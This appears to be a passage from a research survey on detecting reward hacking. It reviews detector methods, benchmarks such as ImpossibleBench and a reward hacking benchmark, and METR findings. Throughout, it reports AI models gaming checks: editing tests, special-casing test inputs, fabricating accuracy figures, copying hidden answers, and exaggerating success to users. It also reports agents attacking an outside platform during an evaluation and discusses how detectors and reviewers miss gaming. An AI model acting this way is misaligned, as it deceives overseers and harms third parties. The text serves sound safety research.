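A detector examines a policy, or a single run of it, and raises an alarm if the policy seems to be gaming its reward. Behaviour and proxy rewards alone can't justify an alarm, so every detector also relies on human knowledge or assumptions, for example about what acceptable behaviour looks like or how much reasoning a task should take.

### Distance from trusted behaviour

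Pan and colleagues published Polynomaly, an early test for detectors, along with their 2022 simulations. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have found acceptable but not necessarily the best, and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic. The policies came from the traffic and COVID simulations and differed in the size of their neural networks. One of the researchers compared the policies' true rewards and labeled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous. The test left out the ambiguous ones.

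The detectors run the unknown policy and regularly compare its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same situation. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, which, unlike KL divergence, have a fixed maximum. A policy's anomaly score is either the mean or the range (largest minus smallest) of these differences.

The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. This measure is called the AUROC, and random guessing gives 50 percent.

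| Simulation and flaw in the proxy | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging traffic, misweighting | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, ontological | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, misweighting | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
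| COVID, ontological | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

No detector worked in every case. The range did best on COVID but was close to chance on the scope error, and the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence did slightly worse than chance on COVID. Someone without the true reward wouldn't know which detector to trust. The samples are also very small. In the bottleneck simulation, nine problematic and three acceptable policies make 27 pairs, so a score of 88.9 percent means the detector ordered 24 of them correctly.

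Pan and colleagues also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged policies that are problematic) and recall (the share of problematic policies that are flagged). They give each detector the threshold with the highest F1, which can only be found with labels. In merging traffic with misweighting, all three detectors reached 0.824, the same F1 as flagging all ten policies, which gives a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1. In five of the fifteen combinations of detector and task, the best F1 was no higher than that from flagging every policy.

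Distance is a crude signal of gaming because a policy can also differ from the trusted one by being better. Comparing actions also misses small differences that add up over time, as in the glucose simulation. The classifier that Laidlaw and colleagues train for their penalty compares visit frequencies instead. In their check on the glucose simulation, its output closely matched the exact ratio of those frequencies, but Liu and colleagues think it is usually trained too briefly. Both papers use the classifier to steer training, so its accuracy at detecting gaming is unknown.

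In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) compare episodes with normal ones instead of with a trusted policy. They ran five learning algorithms in 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and gridworlds, and built six detectors. Four look for unusual sequences of three actions, scores far outside the normal range, odd patterns in the rewards, and unauthorised access to the code that computes the reward. On 2,156 episodes that three experts had labelled, the combined system had a precision of 78.4 percent and a recall of 81.7 percent.

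The other two detectors compare the proxy reward with the true reward, one through their ratio and one through their correlation, so the combined figures don't show how well the system would work without the true reward. The researchers also used the labelled episodes to choose the detectors' thresholds, which may make the results look somewhat better than they would be on new episodes.

### False alarms when gaming is rare

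A detector's precision depends on how common gaming is, so it can differ greatly between testing and use. Suppose gaming occurs in 2 percent of runs, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent (it flags 90 percent of runs with gaming) and a specificity of 95 percent (it flags only 5 percent of runs without gaming).

Of 10,000 runs, 200 involve gaming, and the detector flags 180 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,800 honest runs, which is 490. Only 180 of its 670 alarms, or about 27 percent, are correct.

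In Polynomaly, 38 of the 74 policies were problematic, so about 95 percent of the alarms from a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity would be correct. The precision reported by Shihab and colleagues could also fall if gaming were rarer. If half of their labelled episodes contained gaming, the reported precision and recall would imply false alarms on 22.5 percent of honest episodes. With the same recall and false alarm rate, only about 7 percent of alarms would be correct if 2 percent of episodes contained gaming.

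A detector whose alarms are correct 27 percent of the time can still be useful. It reduces the number of runs that people have to inspect from 10,000 to 670, and only about 0.2 percent of the runs it doesn't flag involve gaming. A second detector with the same accuracy and independent errors could check the 670 flagged runs. It would keep 162 of the correct alarms and about 25 of the false ones, raising precision to 87 percent. But if unusual honest behaviour sets off both detectors, most of the false alarms will remain.

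### Disagreement between estimates

Designers can also train several reward models on the same human comparisons, each from a different random starting point. The models should give similar scores to responses like those in the data. Their scores may differ on unfamiliar responses, because the comparisons don't determine how to score them, so a response with a high average score but widely varying individual scores is suspect. This check misses errors that all the models learn from the comparisons, such as scoring long answers too highly.

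Singha's method gives uncertain rewards less weight instead of raising an alarm. It uses several networks to estimate how much reward will follow an action, and measures uncertainty by how much their estimates vary. If three networks value an action at 2, 10 and 18, the standard deviation is 8, and if all of them value it at 10, the standard deviation is zero. The method also uses the spread of ratings from three simulated annotators.

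Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer incidents of reward hacking in gridworlds, and almost no safety violations even when the ratings contained up to 30 percent noise. Experimenters can count such incidents only where they know which behaviour is an exploit.

The value estimates all learn from the same proxy reward. Once an agent has circled the CoastRunners lagoon thousands of times, they should all assign circling a high value. Disagreement among them is therefore most useful before the agent has repeated an exploit many times. The ratings have a similar weakness. Singha models them as noisy samples of the *proxy* reward, so their spread measures noise around the proxy, not how far the proxy is from the true reward. And since the annotators are simulated, the experiments can't show whether real people disagree where a proxy is wrong.

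### Changing the answer or the test

A score that measures substance should stay the same when someone changes only the form of an answer, and fall when someone damages the content. Suppose a reward model gives a good answer 5 points as plain text and 8 as a bulleted list, and gives a bad answer 4 points as plain text and 7 as a list. The list format adds 3 points and good content adds only 1, so a policy whose score rose by 3 points during training may have learned only to write lists.

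The test requires knowing which changes leave the true reward unchanged. This is much less than knowing the true reward, but it can be hard to judge. Shortening an answer, for example, may remove padding or useful detail. The test also finds only the weaknesses that someone thought to test for. Shihab and colleagues' paper, now titled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, gives this approach a name. The figures in the 2025 version come from the six detectors described above, so they aren't evidence that stress tests work.

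Changing the prompt or the test can show whether a success depended on a loophole. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. To find out whether a model had used this hint, they replaced it with a wrong answer and checked whether the model failed. In another version, the program that checked the answers accepted any negative number, and the researchers rechecked the same answers with a corrected program.

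In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) started with a model that had learned to game its reward in about 40 percent of its attempts at programming tasks with three known loopholes. They trained three copies of it further, each with a different loophole left open and the other two closed. After 60 steps, each copy used its remaining loophole in 49 to 61 percent of attempts. Closing a known loophole therefore gave little evidence about whether a model would stop gaming, because the model could move to another one.

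### Unusually little reasoning

Wang and colleagues used their wrong hints and corrected checks only to label responses. The detector they tested, TRACE, needs neither. It assumes that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem.

The length of the reasoning a model writes before it answers is a poor measure of effort, because the model can copy an answer from the prompt and then write a long justification. TRACE therefore cuts the reasoning off at various points, forces the model to answer at once, and records the average proxy reward at each point. For mathematics, it samples five answers per point. The score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of the reasoning kept. The area is about 0.1 if the forced answers start to pass only after 90 percent of the reasoning, and about 0.8 if they start to pass after 20 percent.

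The alarm threshold is the average score of the same model before training, when it is assumed not to have been gaming the reward. During training, the score rose sharply in models that learned to use a loophole and stayed flat in models trained without one. The length of the reasoning and the KL divergence from the starting model changed similarly in both groups, so a detector based on either would have failed.

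For comparison, Wang and colleagues had a larger language model read the full reasoning and judge whether it showed an exploit. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on prompts that contained hints, then mixed its responses to prompts with and without hints. In mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 score close to 1.0, while the larger model scored about 0.7. In programming, where the prompt contained a full solution and an instruction not to cheat, TRACE reached 0.6 and the larger model stayed below 0.1. TRACE still reached an F1 score above 0.8 when only a quarter of the mathematics problems contained hints, or when half of them had the faulty check.

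The negative-number loophole shows why reading the reasoning can fail to reveal gaming. The model solved the problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer, so nearly all of the text looked honest. But when the model was forced to answer early, its answers were also negative, and they passed long before it had worked anything out.

These tests may make TRACE look more precise than it is. The honest examples included responses to prompts without hints. A model that has learned to copy hints can give a passing early answer whenever a hint is present, even in a run where it would have solved the problem properly. Part of the high score may therefore come from distinguishing prompts with hints from prompts without them.

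The method also needs tasks that require written reasoning. A model may guess the answer to a multiple-choice question immediately, and a model that has become better at easy problems may know the answer early and keep writing. Both would raise the score even if the model used no loophole. If the model was already gaming the reward before training, the threshold is too high and TRACE misses cases. In one programming setup, the smallest model stopped writing any reasoning, so there was nothing for TRACE or the reader to examine.

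TRACE and the reader partly make up for each other's weaknesses. When Wang and colleagues replaced a hint such as 12 with a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3, models took longer to learn the exploit and tended to write the calculation out. A reader with 72 billion parameters could detect these exploits, but it missed the use of direct hints.

TRACE can also help people find a loophole they don't know about. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by their TRACE scores and asked a language model what distinguished the groups. The model correctly identified the problem number as the source of the answers. Grouping the responses by the reader's verdicts didn't reveal this.

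### Signals that come before gaming

Beigi and colleagues looked for warning signs that appear before a model starts gaming its reward. In their programming tasks, the proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete set. The true reward was the share it passed in a complete set, which the models didn't train on. They counted a program as gaming if it passed at least 80 percent of the incomplete set and less than 10 percent of the complete set. One loophole was to return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer.

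At regular points in training, the researchers showed the model the same set of finished programs. For each program, they asked whether it solves the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether there is a specific way it could pass the tests and still fail the task. Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers from 0 to 5. The paper calls the three resulting scores correctness self-assessment, proxy recognition and exploit reasoning.

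They also looked for the same three things in the model's activations, the numbers its network computes internally. For each score, they took the average activations for highly graded answers and subtracted the average for poorly graded ones. The difference is a direction, and activations further along it suggest a higher score.

The table shows when each signal first appeared in the main experiment, on a model with 14 billion parameters.

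| Signal | Training step, from activations | Training step, from answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness self-assessment | 22 | 27 |
| Proxy recognition | 43 | 47 |
| Exploit reasoning | 96 | 103 |

Sustained gaming, defined as a rate of at least 25 percent at two successive checks, began around step 164. The activations seem to give the earliest warning, but Beigi and colleagues calculated the directions from answers at step 200, after gaming had become common. A designer could use these directions at step 22 only if they came from an earlier training run.

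The correctness score is also easy to misread because it rewards a clear verdict on a program, whether or not the verdict is right. At step 40, after this score had passed its threshold, the model still described 82 percent of the exploit programs as correct in its reasoning. By step 200 that share had fallen to 14 percent, and in 74 percent of cases the model wrote that the program failed the task.

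To forecast gaming, Beigi and colleagues calculated the share of known exploit programs on which the model scored at least 4 on each of the three questions. This share passed 35 percent about 40 steps before sustained gaming began. They then examined 200 checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from before that point. Among checkpoints that gamed the reward in fewer than 5 percent of attempts, the gaming rate 20 steps later was 5 percent if the share was low and 37 percent if it was high. Checkpoints with a low share that were already gaming in 15 to 30 percent of attempts reached only 25 percent.

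The combined score therefore predicts something that the current gaming rate doesn't. But both rise during training, and the comparison doesn't hold the training step constant. Checkpoints with high scores may come from later in training, in which case the step count would give some of the same warning.

Several controls make a trivial explanation less likely. Beigi and colleagues took a model that was already gaming its reward and continued training it on random rewards. The combined score fell from 74 to about 15 percent, so further training alone doesn't keep the score high. The activation directions predicted high grades with an AUROC of 85 to 90 percent. Directions from shuffled labels did little better than chance, and directions for coding success also predicted the grades less well than the original directions.

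They also removed the three directions from the activations while the model worked. The gaming rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions, directions from shuffled labels or directions for coding success. Accuracy on ordinary programming problems fell only from 61 to 59 percent, but it fell to 44 percent when they removed the directions for coding success. This suggests that the three directions help cause gaming and aren't just a by-product of it. Removing them is an imperfect remedy, though, because the model also wrote fewer partly correct programs and more that failed the incomplete tests.

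The combined score measures something closer to an ability than to a habit. When Beigi and colleagues switched a model to the true reward, its gaming rate fell from 40 to 3 percent, but its score stayed near 73 percent. An alarm at that point would have been wrong about the model's current behaviour but right about the risk, because sustained gaming returned within 22 steps after they restored the faulty tests, compared with 164 steps the first time. In a comparison of model families, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had the highest score, 82 percent, but gamed its reward less than the other instruction-tuned models.

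The written reasoning gave a weaker signal. About a third of the exploit reasoning in the model's answers to the questions was missing from what it wrote while solving problems. But the questions suggest that a program might pass the tests and fail the task, so the model may have thought of the exploit only when asked, rather than leaving it out of its written reasoning.

### Where the labels come from

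Detectors are meant for tasks whose true reward nobody can calculate, but researchers can test them only where someone can already recognise gaming. They label behaviour as gaming or not by using a formula for the true reward, expert judgement, a more complete set of tests, or a loophole they planted. Each source of labels can make a detector look better or worse than it is.

Hidden tests can make incompetence look like gaming, because an honest attempt with a bug may pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Beigi and colleagues reduce this problem by counting a program as gaming only if it scores below 10 percent on the complete tests, and they put programs that score 10 to 80 percent in a separate category. The wrong hints that Wang and colleagues used are a more direct check, since they show whether the model's success depended on the loophole. But a researcher has to know where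 the loophole is before swapping the hint.

*EvilGenie* labels gaming on programming problems using hidden tests, language models as judges and a check for changes to the test files, and compares the results with human review. The judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and adding the hidden tests improved detection only minimally. Polynomaly left out ambiguous cases, which are harder, so its results describe an easier task than a designer would face.

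Because human labels are expensive, researchers may be tempted to use detectors to label episodes. Shihab and colleagues had experts label only a seventh of their 15,247 episodes and counted each of the others as gaming if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that testing detectors against labels the detectors produced is circular, and they report accuracy only for the episodes that experts labelled.

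Label errors matter most when gaming is rare. If 2 percent of runs involve gaming and 2 percent of honest runs are wrongly labeled as gaming, about half of the runs labeled as gaming are honest. A perfect detector would then appear to miss about half of all gaming. Training against a detector can also weaken it, as Pan et al. and Wang et al. warn.

Researchers can imitate an unknown exploit by building a detector without one kind of exploit and then testing it on that kind. Beigi and colleagues did this with their activation directions, and the AUROC fell slightly, from 85–90 percent to 81–86 percent. This is better evidence than a test on familiar exploits, but the same researchers chose all three loopholes, and each one worked by interfering with the same kind of test program. An exploit that misleads a human judge, for example, could produce quite different activations.

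## Language models: tasks built to expose gaming, and cases found in use

A programmer who asks a language model to fix a bug wants a working program that other people can maintain, and doesn't want the model to break anything else. Nobody can write all this down as a reward function, so researchers who measure gaming in language models need another way to recognise it. Some write tests that no honest solution can pass. Others record everything the model does and search the record for forbidden shortcuts, or have people or another model read the finished solutions. Researchers misclassify different cases with each method, and the rates they report depend heavily on which one they use.

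### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written description. One task is to write a function that counts integers with certain properties. For one input the correct answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. A program can pass only by violating the description, so every pass counts as gaming. Each task has a one-off version, which changes a single expected answer, and a conflicting version, which keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different answer, so that the tests also contradict each other.

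The benchmark contains 103 short algorithm problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 bug fixes in real software projects from SWE-bench. Models could read and edit the tests, and they had up to ten submissions with feedback on failed tests. The prompt told them not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. GPT-5 still passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognised particular tests, or that counted how often a function had run and changed its answer based on the count.

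Small changes to the instructions had large effects on how often models gamed the tests. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 gamed 1 percent and o3 gamed 33 percent under the strict prompt, but both gamed more than 85 percent under each of two looser prompts. One of the looser prompts told the model to follow the specification and pass all tests. No program can do both on these tasks, so it's debatable whether a model that passes is gaming or obeying the other half of the instruction. However, the rates were also above 85 percent under the other looser prompt, which didn't mention passing the tests.

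In the main SWE-bench experiment, models had to keep working for a fixed number of turns. When Zhong and colleagues let them flag a faulty task and quit, GPT-5's gaming rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's fell from 49 to 12 percent, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Much of the OpenAI models' original gaming rate therefore came from having no way to give up.

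A pass is a false positive if the altered test doesn't contradict the task. Another language model wrote the alterations, so Zhong and colleagues ran each altered SWE-bench test on the original human fix and on the unchanged code, both of which should fail. They discarded 8.8 percent of the one-off alterations and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so they couldn't check its tasks this way.

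A further experiment limits how common accidental passes can be. When the tests were hidden, so that a model couldn't tailor its code to them, the pass rate on the impossible SWE-bench tasks dropped to nearly zero. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from code general enough to satisfy unexpected tests. The pass rate also undercounts attempts to game the tests, because it leaves out those that fail.

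### Shortcuts beside an honest solution

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses tasks that a model can solve honestly but that also offer shortcuts, whereas impossible tasks show what a model does when honest work can't succeed. The benchmark's tasks involve processing data, investigating server logs, speeding up code and reconstructing damaged records. A program the model can't access recomputes the right answer, partly on hidden data, to determine whether the run succeeded. The benchmark separately checks for exploits by applying fixed rules to the log of commands and file accesses.

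The two scores can disagree. In one run, o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a large log, which takes about eight tool calls. It found a file of precomputed answers that the task didn't mention, and copied them in two calls. The output was correct, so a hidden test alone would have counted this as an honest success. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented plausible accuracy figures for a machine-learning model it had never trained, and submitted them with an empty model file. The figures passed the visible check, but recomputation on hidden data exposed them.

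The table shows eight of the 13 models. The hard variants need more honest work but offer the same shortcuts.

| Model | Success | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard variants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
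| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Thaman checked the rules by reading 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged runs. Three of the flagged runs were false positives, in which the model had listed a directory without using what it found. None of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. But with a sample of only 50, nearly 6 percent of all unflagged runs could still contain one. The average exploit rate across the 13 models is only 4.6 percent, so the audit can't rule out that the rules miss half of all exploits.

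### What the DeepSeek comparison can show

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training on text. After that, V3 learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone. Thaman's 95 percent confidence intervals for their exploit rates are 0.1 to 2.6 percent for V3 and 10.0 to 18.5 percent for R1-Zero, which correspond to about 2 and 38 exploits, respectively, in 275 scored attempts each. This gap is too large to be due to chance. V3's exploits were mainly the same type as the three false positives, so its real rate might be zero.

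The comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the gap, because R1-Zero also wasn't trained on the example answers, which may have taught V3 to work through a task as instructed. Thaman calls the comparison observational for this reason and reports only an association. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model identically, except that only one gets reinforcement learning. The other developers' models show the same pattern, but they differ in many more ways than V3 and R1-Zero do. The rate for OpenAI's models, for example, rises from 0.9 percent for GPT-4o to 11.8 percent for o3.

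Thaman also argues that the gap appears in all four kinds of task. V3's reported rates for the four kinds lie between 0.4 and 0.8 percent, but each kind had only ten instances of six steps, plus some share of 35 longer runs. A single exploit would give a rate above 1 percent. Unless the paper pools or weights runs in a way it doesn't describe, these four rates can't be right, and the overall comparison is more reliable.

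All 13 models exploited more on the hard variants, where a successful honest run took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Zhong and colleagues found seemingly the opposite: models gamed the impossible versions of easy tasks more often. The results may be compatible, since in both cases models game more when gaming takes little work compared with the alternative. On an impossible task, honest work can't lead to a pass, so difficulty mostly affects the work of gaming, because the model has to understand the code before it can find a way round the test. On Thaman's hard variants, the shortcut takes no more work than before, while the honest route gets longer.

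### Reading the solutions

Code can pass every test without any trickery and still not be what its users want. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had people review an AI agent's proposed code changes to real software projects. Changes that passed all the human-written tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average before the project could accept them, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original programmers had spent on the whole job. METR describes the estimates as rough and subjective. The results show that a gap between the test score and the true reward is normal even in honest work, so a gap alone is poor evidence of gaming.

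Human review is slow, so benchmark developers increasingly use a model as the reviewer. Shetty and Jain (2025) do this for GSO, a benchmark in which models try to make existing code faster. When a solution passes the tests for correctness and speed, GPT-5 compares it with an expert's solution and a written list of criteria. GPT-5 judges each solution several times and the majority verdict is used, but voting doesn't correct mistakes that GPT-5 makes consistently.

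Researchers can use impossible tasks to measure how much gaming such reviewers miss. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude models caught 86 to 89 percent of the gaming on LiveCodeBench, but only 42 to 65 percent on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. The reviewers missed some solutions because the model that wrote them had justified them as preserving compatibility with older versions of the software. It was unclear whether that model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. The researchers could give only an upper limit on the rate of false alarms, because most of the flagged solutions they checked by hand on ordinary tasks were real gaming.

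For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an auditing agent at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. The agent judged that 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the known fix, which the model could find on the web or in the project's history. The score fell sharply when Cursor hid the history and restricted internet access. This supports the audit's finding, though the restriction may also have cut the model off from legitimate sources such as documentation.

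Benchmark scores can sometimes reveal gaming. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the AI company Poolside reports that a model it was training improved by 20 percent on SWE-bench Pro over one weekend, to about 64 percent. Its scores on other benchmarks did not improve similarly, so the developers suspected an exploit and found one. Comparing scores across benchmarks requires no access to the model's reasoning, but it works only if the exploit raises some scores and not others.

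### One model, three time horizons

METR reported gaming by frontier models in June 2025, including attempts by o3 to trick a scoring program by interfering with its clock. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's rates of gaming under different prompts. The original prompt led to gaming in 80 percent of runs, and adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference. When the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, the rate was 95 percent. These percentages could come from as few as 20 runs per prompt, in which case the rise from 80 to 95 percent is only three runs. But these prompts clearly helped much less than the strict one in *ImpossibleBench*, perhaps because the strict prompt gave the model something else to do.

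In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the task in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* presents this as the extreme case of a wider pattern on METR's hardest tasks.

By June 2026, gaming had become common enough to spoil one of METR's main measurements, the 50 percent time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task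 forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three as intended, games four and fails three. If gaming counts as failure, the success rate is 30 percent and the time horizon is below 16 hours. If gaming counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is above 16 hours. Excluding the gamed attempts leaves three successes in six, which puts the horizon at about 16 hours.

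The right figure depends on how the model would have done on those four tasks if it hadn't gamed them. Counting them as failures assumes it would have failed them all, which tends to underestimate its ability. Leaving them out assumes it would have solved them as often as the others, which is doubtful if models game mainly when they are stuck. In METR's data, excluding gamed attempts also removed every result for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting gamed attempts as successes measures a different ability, to pass by any means, which may also be worth knowing.

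The lowest figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest corresponds to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

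Even the lowest figure depends on METR's ability to detect gaming, since METR counts any attempt it misses as an honest success. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so overt. It would worry more about a later model with a much lower measured rate, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### Why the rates can't share a ranking

The percentages in this section measure different things. Zhong and colleagues count passes on tasks that nobody can solve honestly. Thaman counts attempts that break a rule, whether or not they succeed. The 80 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 refers to attempts to game, and Jain's 63 percent is a share of successes. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety and declined to combine results from tests this different. They treat METR's cases as examples from particular tasks and software,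 not as estimates of how common gaming is.

Rates in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, are even harder to compare if the developer doesn't explain the test. The card for Claude Opus 4.1 includes results on impossible tasks, but Zhong and colleagues note that Anthropic didn't disclose how it built or scored the tasks.

It's also unclear whether more capable models game more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally do, but the newer Claude models gamed less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rogero reports that Cursor found gaming increased with capability except among GPT models, and that gaming decreased with capability on a benchmark called SpecBench. Both trends are plausible, because more capable models find both exploits and honest solutions more easily.

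Rogero also summarises one of the few studies of ordinary use. The research organisation Transluce searched transcripts of real programming sessions for cases where models exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, and nearly 2 percent of the sessions contained severe cases. The study reflects what users experience more closely than any benchmark does, but the researchers had to infer from each conversation what the user wanted.

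### Where the formal definitions fit

In most of the theory, an agent optimises the proxy during training. Nobody trained GPT-5 on the altered tests in *ImpossibleBench*, so the benchmark score is a proxy only in the sense that the model acts to raise it. The model presumably learned to do this from other tasks that rewarded passing tests.

A case from OpenAI's training matches the theory better. Rogero recounts that OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, which happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on it mentioned such creatures more and more. Here the proxy is the reward model, a known function that training optimised, and the model before this training is an obvious reference policy.

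The table sets out what the definitions require for this case and four others.

| Case | Proxy | Whose true reward | Possible reference policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible tasks | Passing the altered tests | The experimenters': follow the description | A model that also does ordinary tasks |
| Thaman's tasks | Passing the visible checks | The designer's: correct output, or correct output by permitted steps | V3, when judging R1-Zero |
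| Retrieved bug fixes | Passing the project's tests | The benchmark's designers': solve the problem unaided | The same model without access to the fix |
| Poolside's training run | Score on SWE-bench Pro | The developer's: general programming skill | The model before the weekend |
| Goblins | Score from the reward model | OpenAI's: a likeable style | The model before this training |

The definition by Skalse and colleagues fits the impossible tasks exactly. A policy that follows the description fails the tests and one that games them passes, so the description and the tests rank these policies in opposite orders. The definition by Laidlaw and colleagues doesn't fit, because every pass on an impossible task is a violation, which makes the correlation negative and disqualifies the tests as a proxy.

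Adding ordinary tasks changes this. Suppose a reference policy solves 72 of 90 ordinary tasks and games 5 of 10 impossible ones. The correlation between passing and doing the right thing is 0.72. The proxy is also hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, because a policy that edits every test gets a perfect score and does nothing right. But a model that solves all 90 ordinary tasks and games all 10 impossible ones does the right thing 90 times, while the reference policy does so 77 times. By their threshold the model isn't gaming, although it would get the worst possible score on *ImpossibleBench*.

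Thaman's comparison has a similar problem. If the true reward measures only correct output, R1-Zero did better than V3 (a success rate of 81.2 percent against 77.8), so it isn't gaming when V3 is the reference policy. It does worse only if the true reward also covers how the model got its answer. Most people would include this, since a model that copies answers will fail when there is nothing to copy. But the definition doesn't specify what the true reward should cover, so the benchmark's designer has to decide.

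Thaman's attempts to prevent exploits show the effect of the policy set most clearly. He restricted access to files, protected the scoring programs and verified intermediate steps. These measures remove policies from the set, as closing off the Lagoon does in the two-state example, without changing what the model has learned. The exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while success stayed almost the same (83.2 against 82.8 percent). The 6.5 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the average of 4.6 percent for the listed models, but the fall is large from either starting point.

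Whether retrieving an existing bug fix counts as gaming depends on whose true reward is used. SWE-bench Pro is meant to test whether a model can solve a problem, so looking up the answer defeats its purpose, but a programmer with the same bug would be delighted if the model found an existing fix. Poolside's case is uncertain because the exploit raised one score and apparently left the others unchanged, so the model may have been no worse than before the weekend. If so, the gain in the proxy was useless, but it was not gaming as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

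Memorising answers raises a model's score without exploiting a loophole in the scoring, so it isn't gaming. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which means that they had seen these tasks in training. Their scores therefore overstate how well they would do on new problems.

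In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, in a case that fits none of the definitions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many of them had tasks that were impossible by mistake. They also believed that the scorer would check whether they had reached the answer in the intended way, but METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check.

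The agents were therefore trying to satisfy a scorer that didn't exist. The formal definitions treat the proxy as the function someone actually uses, so they don't account for an agent's mistaken belief about it. The true reward is also incomplete if it covers only what OpenAI wanted from the evaluation, because the damage fell on another company. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted attributes come closest to describing this harm. The policy set causes the most trouble in practice, because an evaluation meant to stay inside a sandbox isn't designed to account for attacks on outsiders. A guarantee like Laidlaw and colleagues' wouldn't have applied either, because it covers only behaviour that the reference policy sometimes shows.
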